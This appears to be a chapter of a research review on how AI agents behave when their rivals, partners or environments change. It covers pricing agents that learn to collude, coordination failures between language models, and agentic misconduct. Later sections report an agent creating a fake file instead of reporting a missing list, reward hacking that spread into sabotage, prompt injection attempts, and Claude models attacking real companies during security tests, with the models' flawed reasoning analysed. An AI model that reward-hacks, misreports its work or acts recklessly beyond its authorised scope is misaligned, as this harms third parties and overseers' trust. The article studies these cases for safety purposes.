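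A real punishment rule may also react to price rises, so that test doesn't settle whether the agents learned one. The calculation of a rival's best plan is stronger evidence against this. The agents' response makes a single price cut unprofitable, but a rival that planned further ahead could still gain by undercutting. The high prices seem to last partly because neither agent ever tries such a plan.

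### Moving the agents to new rivals

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (*Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, 2022) tested whether the high prices would persist when the agents faced new rivals. They trained pairs of Q-learning agents in a similar market, with 20 prices and eight levels of production cost. Before the change of rival, the average profit gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.87 across cost levels.

They then took one agent from each of two separate training runs, stopped all learning, and put the two together with random starting prices. In the first test, the runs differed only in their random seed. This is cross-play, a pure partner shift for each agent because costs, customers and available prices are unchanged. Profits fell to the competitive level on average, and further rounds of play didn't restore them. In the second test, the new rival also had different costs, and the profit gain was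 72% lower on average than in training. Most of the remaining gain went to the firm with the lower costs.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a similar collapse in the original 15-price market. Their index uses the same formula with prices in place of profits. It fell from 0.669 to 0.134 when they paired agents from different runs, which means the average price fell from about 1.78 to 1.53.

Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the collapse to each agent overfitting its policy to the rival it trained with. Two pairs of agents could settle on the same high price and still respond quite differently at other prices.

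To see why that matters, suppose a market has three prices (high, middle and low), agents from one training run follow rule A, and agents from another follow rule B.

- **Rule A:** charge high if both firms charged high last time, or if both charged low. Otherwise charge low.
- **Rule B:** charge high if both firms charged high last time, or if both charged middle. Otherwise charge middle.

Two A agents reach the high price within two rounds from any start, because they first meet at the low price and then go up together. Two B agents do the same by way of the middle price. But when A meets B, A charges the low price until its rival matches it, while B charges the middle price until its rival matches it. They reach the high price only if they start there, and from the other eight starting points, A charges low and B charges middle forever.

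This fits another result from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso. When they paired agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price, the index still fell to 0.138. They describe the collapse as an out-of-distribution failure, because a new rival leads each agent into unfamiliar situations.

The agents haven't learned to compete, either. Their average price in the rematches was close to the competitive price, but individual prices were sometimes the lowest on the list and otherwise spread over a wide band above it. Few of the agents were responding sensibly to their new rivals.

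### Agents that can't see the rival's price

Eschenbaum and colleagues then restricted the agents' strategies by letting each agent observe only its own last price, which left it 20 situations to learn instead of 400. In training, the restricted agents reached high profits only at the higher cost levels. But where they did, their profits with a new rival were virtually the same as in training.

Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute this to simpler patterns that are less specific to the training rival. The design suggests an even simpler reason. Once learning has stopped, an agent that sees only its own last price sets the same sequence of prices whatever its rival does, so a new rival can't disrupt its pricing. A rule such as "go one step up until you reach the high price" leads to the high price against any rival.

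For the same reason, such an agent can't punish a price cut. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, a firm facing a rival fixed at the monopoly price would earn the most by charging about 1.66. It would earn 0.41 per round instead of 0.34, while the rival would earn 0.20, less than under competition. The restricted agents are therefore robust to strangers trained in the same way, but not to a rival that looks for the best reply. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let the agents keep learning after the move, the agents earned less than with fixed policies.

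### A failure that customers would welcome

The agents fail seriously by the measure of their training reward when they meet a new rival, because they lose most or all of the extra profit they had learned to make. Customers, however, get lower prices. Whether a distribution shift does harm therefore depends on what the agent was doing before and who gained from it. The pricing agents lost a behaviour that only the firms would want, unlike the Hanabi players, who lost a skill that everyone in the game wanted them to have.

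Robustness can preserve bad behaviour as well as good. Methods that prepare a household robot for unfamiliar people might also help a pricing agent keep prices high with unfamiliar competitors. A benchmark that scored agents only by how much reward they kept after a shift would rank the restricted pricing agents above the ones whose high prices collapsed.

This affects what a competition authority should look for. Eschenbaum and colleagues argue that the greater danger may be that firms coordinate the design of their agents, for instance by agreeing on what the agents observe. The high prices could then survive when the agents met, even if each firm had trained its agent separately.

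### Learning to charge high prices again

Firms could, however, let their agents keep learning. Calvano and colleagues rematched their agents with learning on but random exploration off. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered to somewhat below 0.85 in less than a tenth of the original training time. Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that continued learning restored high profits, but considered this relearning too slow to be practical in a real market.

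Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, estimated that the earlier recovery took roughly 40,000 rounds and tested whether agents could recover faster. They let each firm choose from ten combinations of starting policy and learning rate, then looked for choices that neither firm would want to change. In one such case, both firms started with policies that had colluded in training and used a learning rate of 0.5, compared with 0.15 in the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues. These agents reached a profit gain of about 0.7 within 10,000 rounds.

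How long this takes in practice depends on how often prices change. Luo and colleagues use Amazon's 15-minute updates as a guide.

| | Rounds | Time with one round every 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Original training (Eschenbaum and colleagues) | over 2 million on average | over 57 years |
| Relearning with a new rival (Calvano and colleagues) | roughly 40,000 | about 14 months |
| Faster relearning (Luo and colleagues) | 10,000 | about 3 months |

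At one round per minute, 10,000 rounds would take about a week. The objection is therefore largely right for similar firms that stay in the market together, and customers might benefit from a change of rival for only a few months.

The recovery is less reliable when firms differ. Luo and colleagues found that high prices no longer persisted when one firm's costs were 0.8 and the other's 1. Calvano and colleagues had reported a profit gain of 0.76 even when one firm's costs were twice the other's, but those agents had trained together with identical learning settings. In Luo and colleagues' tests, collusion was also weaker over 3,000 rounds or when the agents' starting estimates of future profit were pessimistic.

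Frequent changes of rival would interrupt the recovery but may not prevent it. Calvano and colleagues trained agents in a market that one firm entered and left at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average. The profit gain fell below 0.6 but stayed well above the competitive level.

### Language models as pricing agents

A firm can also have a language model set its prices by giving it written instructions and a record of recent rounds. Unlike a Q-learning agent, the model hasn't trained for a million rounds against one rival, so it can't have adapted to that rival in the same way. Experiments with language-model agents test which rivals and market conditions allow high prices to develop, but they don't directly test whether a trained habit transfers.

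In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise long-term profit and short-sighted agents to maximise short-term profit. The table gives the average price as a percentage above the competitive level.

| Sellers in the market | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
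| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less access to price data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning agent with a fixed policy | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers lowered prices, but a difference in model size had little effect on them. The larger model set a high price first and the smaller one followed, although they took much longer to settle than two models of the same size. Keppo and colleagues liken their Q-learning result to an earlier finding from the German petrol market, where pricing software raised margins only when all the local competitors had adopted it.

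*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) mixed models from different developers. Four firms competed for 200 rounds, each using a cheap version of Claude, Gemini, GPT or DeepSeek with little or no reasoning. When all four firms used the same model, the profit gain was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek, with no gain for GPT.

Mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets, but the result depended on which models were present. Gemini opened with the highest prices, and markets that included it were more collusive than their members' single-model markets. Claude followed its rivals' prices down, and markets that included it were less collusive. Only the market with one firm per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In mixed markets, Gemini kept prices up but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek,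 because they undercut it by a few cents and it seldom responded.

The experiments were short and used small models, so the ranking may not hold for other models. But the results are good evidence that an unfamiliar rival does not always bring prices down.

The GPT markets also show that profit gain can be low even when prices are high. GPT's prices had drifted above the monopoly level, where firms lose so many customers that their profits fall. In Lee's market, four firms that all charged about 2.71 would earn the same as four that charged the competitive price of 1.33, so their profit gain would be zero even though customers were paying about twice as much.

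## Language-model agents from different developers working together

The pricing agents learned about one another only from prices and sales. Language-model agents that share a task also exchange text, so they can agree on a convention before they need it, but they can also misinterpret each other's messages.

### How a partner's messages reach the agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how a language-model agent works. The model writes a plan and an action, then software called the *harness* carries out the action and returns the result to the model as more text, and the loop repeats. Additional software, the *scaffold*, connects the model to tools such as web search and files, and often to a memory that outlasts a single conversation. The developer's written instructions set the agent's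 role.

Training produced the model's weights, which normally stay fixed while the agent works. What the agent does next depends on the text in front of the model:

π(action | instructions, memory, tool results, partner's messages)

A new partner immediately changes the messages an agent receives. It soon changes the agent's other inputs too, because the partner's actions affect what the tools return and what goes into memory. Messages usually stay in the input for the rest of the task, so an unusual first message can influence every later step. When a new fleet arrived in Robot A's corridor, the approaching robots looked the same as before and only their behaviour differed, but a new language-model partner may bring unfamiliar inputs and unfamiliar behaviour at once.

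Outsiders rarely know what a model's training contained, so they can't easily tell which messages are unfamiliar to it. Reid and colleagues point out that developers train most language models to serve a single user, and generally don't train them to question that user's authority. An agent may therefore treat another agent's message as a legitimate instruction. The shift can also go unnoticed, for example when a company builds a service agent for human customers and those customers start sending agents of their own.

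### Two halves of a maze

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on a task that separates skill at solving mazes from skill at collaborating. Two agents must find a route through a maze on a 6-by-6 grid. Each has a text map with about half the cells hidden at random, and together the two maps show every cell. The agents must agree on each move, and they have up to 50 turns of conversation. Apart from a required phrase that ends the task, their messages can take any form.

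Another model, GPT-4.1, extracts the agreed moves from the conversation. A program then checks them against the real maze under many coordinate systems and keeps the most favourable reading. The score is

(a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position. If the route takes 8 moves and the agents stop 2 short of the goal, they score 0.75. If they end up 10 moves away, they score −0.25.

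Davidson and colleagues first gave each model the whole map of a maze, then both half-maps, and finally paired it with a copy of itself, giving each one half of the map. With the whole map, most models scored above 0.5 and about half solved nearly every maze. Dividing the map significantly hurt only about a third of the models, but working with a copy hurt almost all of them. The losses were especially large for small models distilled from larger ones, that is, trained on the larger models' outputs.

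Differences between developers' models can't explain this loss, since both agents were the same model. The test also differs from self-play in Hanabi, where the agents had trained together. Two copies of a language model have the same habits but may never have worked together before. The comparison between solo and paired work isn't perfectly even, because a model working alone could review its whole solution, while a pair had to negotiate every move.

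Agents with the same habits can still interpret a message differently. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one agent wrote positions as (row, column) and the other read them as (column, row). The start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5) are the same in either order, so neither agent could detect the mistake from those positions.

### Who sends the first message

Davidson and colleagues also paired different models. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini together averaged 0.77 when o3 sent the first message and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did.

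Sample conversations suggest why. o3 opened by defining a coordinate system, stating the starting position, asking for the missing cells and proposing the next steps. GPT-4.1 mini opened by explaining the map's symbols but set up no coordinate system. When o3 replied to such an opening, it partly copied the style and planned about one move ahead instead of reconstructing the whole map. In a larger sample of conversations, pairs that did more of this groundwork scored significantly better.

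In another test, o3 wrote only the first message, and then a copy of the weaker model took over. This raised scores substantially, even though o3 had seen only half the map and couldn't have supplied the route. When two weak models began the conversation and o3 joined later, it helped less the longer they had talked. Early requests for help in CoinRun may have worked well for a similar reason.

A mixed pair seldom did better than its stronger member did with a copy of itself. Some pairs, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with GPT-4.1 mini, did worse than either member did with its own copy. These low scores are the clearest sign of partner shift in the maze results, because a lack of skill in one member can't explain them. Flash-Lite also gained nothing from working with the stronger GPT-4.1, but did well with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is from the same developer. Grok 3 mini was an unusually good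 partner. It kept most of its score with weaker models, apparently because it challenged their wrong moves instead of deferring.

### Cat & Dog

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used much smaller games to find out where coordination fails. In Cat & Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. The team gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too, which takes 5 points from the team, or she can signal by turning a light on or off, which takes none. She can also end the game for a reward of 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess for a reward of 0.5.

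"Light on means cat" would work perfectly if both players used it, and so would "light on means dog". But they can't agree on one beforehand. If p is the chance that Bob reads the light as Alice meant it, and he guesses accordingly, signalling earns on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5, so signalling is better only if p is above 0.75. Between strangers with no reason to prefer either meaning, p is 0.5 and signalling earns nothing on average. Removing the wall corresponds to the 0.9 lever in the lever game.

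Pairs of different frontier models averaged well below 5. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its reasoning that neither meaning was inherently better but settled on "on means cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on means dog" the natural convention in its own reasoning. Gemini chose the same meaning consistently, so it coordinated well with its own copies, and a test with only those copies would have made it look like an excellent partner.

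Grok, Ministral and Qwen3-Max had no usable convention. When Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same situation 100 times, these three turned the light on for both animals, so the signal carried no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best policy. They removed the wall as Alice, and as Bob they declined to guess when the light was their only evidence.

Newer models and longer reasoning don't reliably improve coordination. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often when they reasoned for longer, but longer reasoning made coordination worse for Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini.

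Changes that did not affect the rewards also altered the agents' behaviour. The GPT models removed the wall more often when the light could be red or blue instead of on or off. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from about 75%. Instead, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. The model behaved as though a copy would share its idea of the natural convention, although it had no consistent idea of what that convention was.

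### What the wording adds

The problem extends beyond one game. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of nine small games when each played with copies of itself.

Hayler and colleagues also tested *code agents*, which write a program for both players in advance instead of choosing each move during play. These programs did well when paired with themselves but much worse with separately written programs, even ones by the same model. Many relied on alphabetical order or on treating "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, and these rules can give opposite meanings to the light. Alphabetical order can also reverse between languages, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

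Labels can also help agents coordinate. In one game, code agents independently matched A with 1 and C with 2, and scored almost perfectly with unfamiliar partners. Methods such as other-play, which ignore the order of labels, would get a safer but smaller reward in that game.

But a helpful label can conflict with another sensible cue. Hayler and colleagues built a version of the lever game in which one lever gave the highest reward, 1.01, and a big red arrow marked a different one. Following either cue would work if both players did so, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher reward.

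Hayler and colleagues attribute the failures to a poor grasp of the coordination problem, not recognising that no convention exists, and weak reasoning about what the partner will believe. Their experiments don't separate these causes. They also noticed that the models were strongly averse to giving up 5 points to remove the wall, which may be a simpler explanation for some of the bad choices in Cat & Dog.

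### Coordination-friendly definitions

They propose a short text, called a *coordination-friendly definition*, that all developers could add to their agents' instructions. The hand-written version tells an agent to avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. The agent checks this by considering whether a different signalling convention would work equally well, or whether the players could swap roles. In Cat & Dog, this check rules out using the light but allows removing the wall.

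With this text in their instructions, agents from different developers consistently removed the wall and earned 5. Failure rates fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. Code agents improved in only two games. They changed their programs in response to the text, but the programs often overlooked unusual cases.

Hayler and colleagues then had one language model propose and revise definitions, scoring each by how well code agents coordinated in two games. The resulting definition was about two-thirds shorter than the hand-written one. Under this definition, agents should prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations the partner might have, and avoid those that work only if the partner infers one unstated reason. Grok 4.1 Fast did better with it than with the hand-written version when choosing its own moves, although the search had used only code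 agents. Gains for pairs of different models were modest.

These definitions are essentially other-play written in words. They don't need a list of relabellings, but they work best if the other developer adopts them too. They can also make agents too cautious. In games where players had time to form a convention, agents with the hand-written definition kept taking the safe option. Hayler and colleagues prefer this failure to agents confidently following conflicting conventions. That seems right for a single meeting with high stakes, but two agents that will work together for months would lose a lot by never risking a signal.

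### Teams that lose less

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had language models play Hanabi, a card game with limited hints, in teams of two to five. The models had to keep their own notes on what everyone knew. Teams of only Grok 3 mini averaged 14.9 points out of 25, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. In five-player games, the single Grok 3 mini player raised the team's score by about 1.7 points.

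Hanabi agents trained by self-play lost most of their score with unfamiliar partners because they relied on private codes. Language models presumably rely more on the literal meaning of hints and on strategies that people have written about, so they score lower than self-play agents when paired with copies of themselves but lose less with unfamiliar partners. Ramesh and colleagues call their result preliminary, and it comes from a single combination of models.

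Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* that copies of the same model can sometimes coordinate without exchanging messages. They told each of 13 models that the other players were running the same model, then had all the players choose an action once, at the same time. They compared the results with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

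Suppose the players earn 3 and 2 if both choose A, 2 and 3 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each picks their favourite 60% of the time and earns 1.2 on average, for a joint payoff of 2.4. Sinishaw and colleagues turn a joint payoff x into a score

s = (x − N) / (O − N) if x ≥ N, and (x − N) / (N − W) otherwise,

where N is the joint payoff at the worst symmetric equilibrium, O the best possible and W the worst possible. If both players choose A, x is 5 and the score is 1. If each insists on their favourite, x is 0 and the score is −1.

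Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the baseline in nearly all the two-player games. The 11 smaller models usually made partial gains in games where the players had to choose the same action, but several scored below −0.5 in games where they had to choose different actions. Identical reasoning helps two copies of a model make the same choice but makes it harder for them to take different roles.

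The advantage mostly disappeared in larger groups. Sinishaw and colleagues formed two teams of two or three agents each. With two actions, 8 of the 11 smaller models scored below the baseline in three of the six kinds of game. With three actions, nearly all the scores were negative. The number of ways in which n teammates can split between k actions is

(n + k − 1)! / [n! (k − 1)!]

so three teammates can split in 4 ways with two actions and 10 ways with three. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that this makes teammates' choices harder to anticipate. They left the two frontier models out of the team games because of the cost, so it isn't known whether those models would lose their advantage too.

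### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in what the agents had to agree on and in how they could do it.

| | Partners | Communication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Copies and mixed pairs | Free conversation | Large losses with copies; mixed pairs mostly no better than their stronger member |
| Hayler and colleagues, Cat & Dog | Copies and mixed pairs | One light | Mixed pairs far below the safe reward |
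| Ramesh and colleagues | Copies and one mixed combination | Hints allowed by the rules | Mixed teams between the two models |
| Sinishaw and colleagues | Copies only | None | Above the baseline in most two-player games, mostly below it in larger groups |

The results disagree partly because they are measured against different baselines. Davidson and colleagues compare a pair of agents with a single agent that has all the information, which is a high standard. Sinishaw and colleagues use the worst symmetric equilibrium, which can be a very low one, so the same pair could score below the first baseline and above the second.

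A misunderstanding also does more damage in some games than in others. In Cat & Dog, misreading the light once turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 10. A Hanabi team can survive two misplayed cards, and Ramesh and colleagues let it keep its points even after the third. The rules of Hanabi also fix the literal meaning of each hint, and the agents chose from a list of legal moves, whereas the maze agents had to invent their own coordinates. But the choice of game can't be the whole explanation, because in a smaller version of Hanabi, Hayler and colleagues found that most failures came from clashing assumptions, such as whether a hint about a card means that the partner should play it.

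An agent's scaffold (its prompt and supporting software) may affect its score as much as its partner does. Ramesh and colleagues report that DeepSeek R1 averaged 14.2 points in two-player Hanabi with a simple prompt, compared with 6 in an earlier benchmark. When agents had to keep their own notes instead of receiving deductions from the game software, o4-mini's score fell by about 3.7 points, more than twice the gain from a stronger teammate.

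In these mixed-model tests, the researchers wrote the instructions for both sides. Real agents from two companies would differ in their instructions, tools and memory as well as their models. The tests may therefore understate the shift, although a company's instructions can also make its agent a better partner than the model alone would be.

### Shared files and ambiguous orders

A mixed team can also go wrong without a clash of conventions. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, were organising an event. o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name instead of reporting that the list didn't exist.

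Agents that came across the file treated it as evidence that the list was real. The four agents each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. This was a self-caused shift, because the agents had added a false clue to the environment they all relied on. Using models from different developers did not prevent it.

Agents at different companies can also agree on a message's format but not on its meaning. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent sends an order for coffee with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July. Every field is correctly filled in, so nobody notices the mistake until the delivery fails to arrive or the wrong amount arrives.

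### Counterparts with other interests

A supplier's agent may also have reasons to mislead. It can claim to have finished a job it hasn't, or keep an agreement until the stakes are highest and then break it. Reid and colleagues note that agents have bargained in bad faith in simulated trading and investment. Even a stated commitment to fair dealing may not prevent this, because each agent has to interpret the commitment as it works. A more capable agent may also find a flaw in the other's behaviour and exploit it.

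In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from its user. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, in which Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempts in 72 hours. The count does not measure how often the attempts succeeded. A market-research agent that collects forum posts could encounter the same attack.

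Ordinary customers could produce unfamiliar behaviour, even without a hostile agent, if many of them use similar agents that react to the same signal. Reid and colleagues imagine an insurer that lowers its price slightly. Thousands of shopping agents switch to it at once, the insurer raises its price in response, and the agents all move to the next-cheapest company. A pricing agent that learned from human customers, who seldom compare prices every hour, would have little experience of this cycle.

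### Signs of a changed partner

A company usually can't inspect its partner's agent. Reid and colleagues point out that it can't even see which model the partner uses unless the companies' agreement requires disclosure. Notice of a planned model change would be the earliest warning that the partner's agent may behave differently.

Without notice of a change, the company can still use its own logs to count badly formatted messages, failed tool calls, turns per task and refusals. A sustained rise in any of these suggests that something has changed, though not necessarily for the worse. For example, conversations may get longer because the partner is confused or because it is careful and asks for missing details.

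Disagreements are similarly ambiguous. In the mazes, the odds that two copies of the same model would disagree were 0.6 times the odds for a mixed pair, so a rise in disagreements could indicate a new partner. But strong models were more likely than medium ones to dispute strategy or the meaning of terms, so an alarm based on such disputes would go off more often for some of the best partners. Checking whether the opening messages establish a coordinate system could warn of trouble before the first move. Davidson and colleagues showed that establishing one is related to success, but they didn't build an alarm based on it.

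The CUSUM alarm used for simulated machines would also work on simple counts. Suppose 2% of a partner's messages normally have a formatting error, and an update raises this to 10%. Each faulty message adds ln(0.10/0.02), or about 1.61, to the running total, and each correct one subtracts about 0.085. After the update, the total rises by about 0.084 per message on average. With a threshold of 10, the alarm would sound after roughly 120 messages, about 12 of them faulty. If errors are independent, false alarms would come at least 22,000 messages apart on average. A delay of 120 messages is short for agents that exchange thousands of messages a day, but far too long for a pair that negotiates one contract a month.

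### Recommended controls and how to test them

Reid and colleagues don't prescribe particular controls, because the right ones depend on the stakes. They offer a set of options that companies can choose from. Within one company, these include:

- logging every action, message and intermediate result under an identity for each running agent
- replacing free text between agents with fixed fields, which software can check for missing information
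- recording what the receiving agent inferred from a message, as well as the message itself
- labelling shared files with their origin, which would have exposed the empty contact list
- checking each handoff with fixed rules or a second language model, and returning to a saved state if something has gone wrong

When several companies are involved, Reid and colleagues suggest a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed, with each company signing the records of its own agents. A marketplace operator could also look for patterns across all the agents, such as synchronised price changes, and automatically pause trading when it finds them.

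A language model that checks another model's work may miss its errors. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, studied more than 350 models and found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using a different model as the checker helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's.

Reid and colleagues do not report a detection delay or false alarm rate for these handoff checks, and little evidence of either seems to have been published for monitors of mixed agent teams. They recommend tests in which engineers deliberately corrupt a message, delay a reply or make two tools contradict each other, then see whether the system contains the fault. They also recommend adding known errors to the cases that human reviewers see. Engineers could measure the delay by recording the time from each injected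 fault to the alarm, and the false alarm rate by running the same monitor on ordinary work.

Such tests cover only the faults that engineers think to inject. The coffee order would pass a format check every time, and neither agent would report an error or need an extra turn. Comparing what the two agents inferred would reveal the mistake on the first order, but each company has only its own agent's records, so the two would have to agree to share them.

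## Language models trained on chat and closed tests, then given live tools

A language model can face unfamiliar conditions even when it works alone. Its developers may do much of its safety training with conversations and test its more dangerous skills on simulated networks. They or their customers then connect the same model to tools that send messages, run code and change records on machines that other people depend on.

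### From answering to acting

In a conversation, the model outputs text, which a person can usually check for errors before acting on it. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, point out that an agent with access to a financial account can turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse, and may repeat it before anyone notices. They consider output filters, content moderation and training on human feedback useful for agents but not sufficient. Agents are also exposed to prompt injection, because current models don't reliably separate instructions from the other text they read. In a benchmark of 1,054 cases that Syed and colleagues cite, such attacks succeeded about one time in four against an agent based on GPT-4, an older model.

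Safety training on chat prompts leaves out many of the situations a model meets when it uses tools. In chat, a harmful request typically comes in a user's message, and the model learns to refuse it. In an agentic task, the opportunity for harm may come at the 300th step, after a string of error messages, when nobody has asked for anything harmful. A model that reliably refuses harmful chat requests may have learned little about how to act in that situation.

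*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study, found this gap within a single model. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments where the cheats worked. It learned *reward hacking*, or earning reward without doing the task as intended. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, including attempting sabotage as a coding agent. Safety training with chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved on agentic tasks.

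Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that the cheats were acceptable. The last may work because a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to connect cheating with breaking rules in general.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a later experiment with 80 training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. After training on them, a model would attack simulated outside systems to complete a task. Neither the same model before this training nor several released models misbehaved to the same degree. In one simplified simulation, a model trained to cheat attacked a mock version of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 38% of runs. Anthropic found no such attacks by eight of its production models.

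Habits learned in one training environment can also spread to others. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, though some of its other training tasks did. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

### A test network with a way out

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's first account of the incidents is *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

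Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. It set no limits on where they could look for the information. But the test machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

This changes the transition dynamics, since a command that should have reached only a mock machine could now reach someone's real one. The change is also hard to detect. Designers make test networks look realistic on purpose, so a realistic target alone is not clear evidence that the exercise has ended.

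The incidents began in different ways:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** couldn't get the information from its intended target. It then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and attacked it in four separate runs. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
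- **An internal research model** lost its target when the test environment shut it down partway through. The model went looking for it elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found the three incidents among 141,006 test runs, and on 27 July it notified the organisations and Irregular. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that two of the organisations had been unaware of the activity and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

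The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so it went undetected for about three months. Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which it found in August. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and also broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other similarly severe case.

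The public registry did much better. Its security systems removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, although the 15 installations had already happened by then. The systems did not have to identify the publisher as an AI system to remove the package.

### What the agents' records show

Mythos 5 saw many signs that it was on the real internet, including genuine domain names and a registration page with bot protection. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real registry would be a real attack and unacceptable. It later dismissed this concern, partly because it didn't recognise the issuers of the sites' security certificates and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. A model's training data ends some time before people use it, so the correct date can look like part of a simulation.

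Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions, one result at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's written reasoning clearly called the results real in only 1% of cases, treated them as part of the simulation in 72%, and didn't address the question in 27%. The model could therefore recognise most of the evidence, but rarely did so during its task.

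The internal research model took the question more seriously and ran experiments to find out whether the internet was real, but concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. Separate copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence from this period pointed to the real internet, while the model's own reasoning read only 31% that way. Some of the evidence was misleading, such as implausibly fast replies. Much later, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it outside the exercise and stopped attacking it.

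Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real website with real users. It continued because it assumed the site was part of the exercise, since the site was reachable from the test network and the names matched. Anthropic inserted questions at various points in the transcript. The model said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model said every time that it did not cover such a system.

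The early Opus 4.6 model never described its surroundings as simulated. In 87% of its reasoning passages, it treated the machines it was attacking as part of the exercise, and in 1% it raised the possibility that they belonged to somebody else. Asking whether the agent knew it was on the real internet is therefore too narrow, because a real system can still be part of a test that its owner has agreed to.

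### An unrecognised shift or poor judgement

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had given the models false information, and they had done what the exercise asked. On this view, the models failed to recognise a shift and would have behaved acceptably if they had recognised it.

By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment and also blamed two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to others to finish a task.

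The best evidence on the question comes from replays. The researchers cut off a transcript shortly before a harmful action or at a decision to stop, changed what the model would read next, and let it continue many times. In the table, "carried on" means that Mythos 5 acted outside its test environment, Opus 4.7 interacted with the real company's site, or the internal model did not back away from its target within ten actions.

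| Model | What the researchers changed | Carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added signs of a real system | about 45% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
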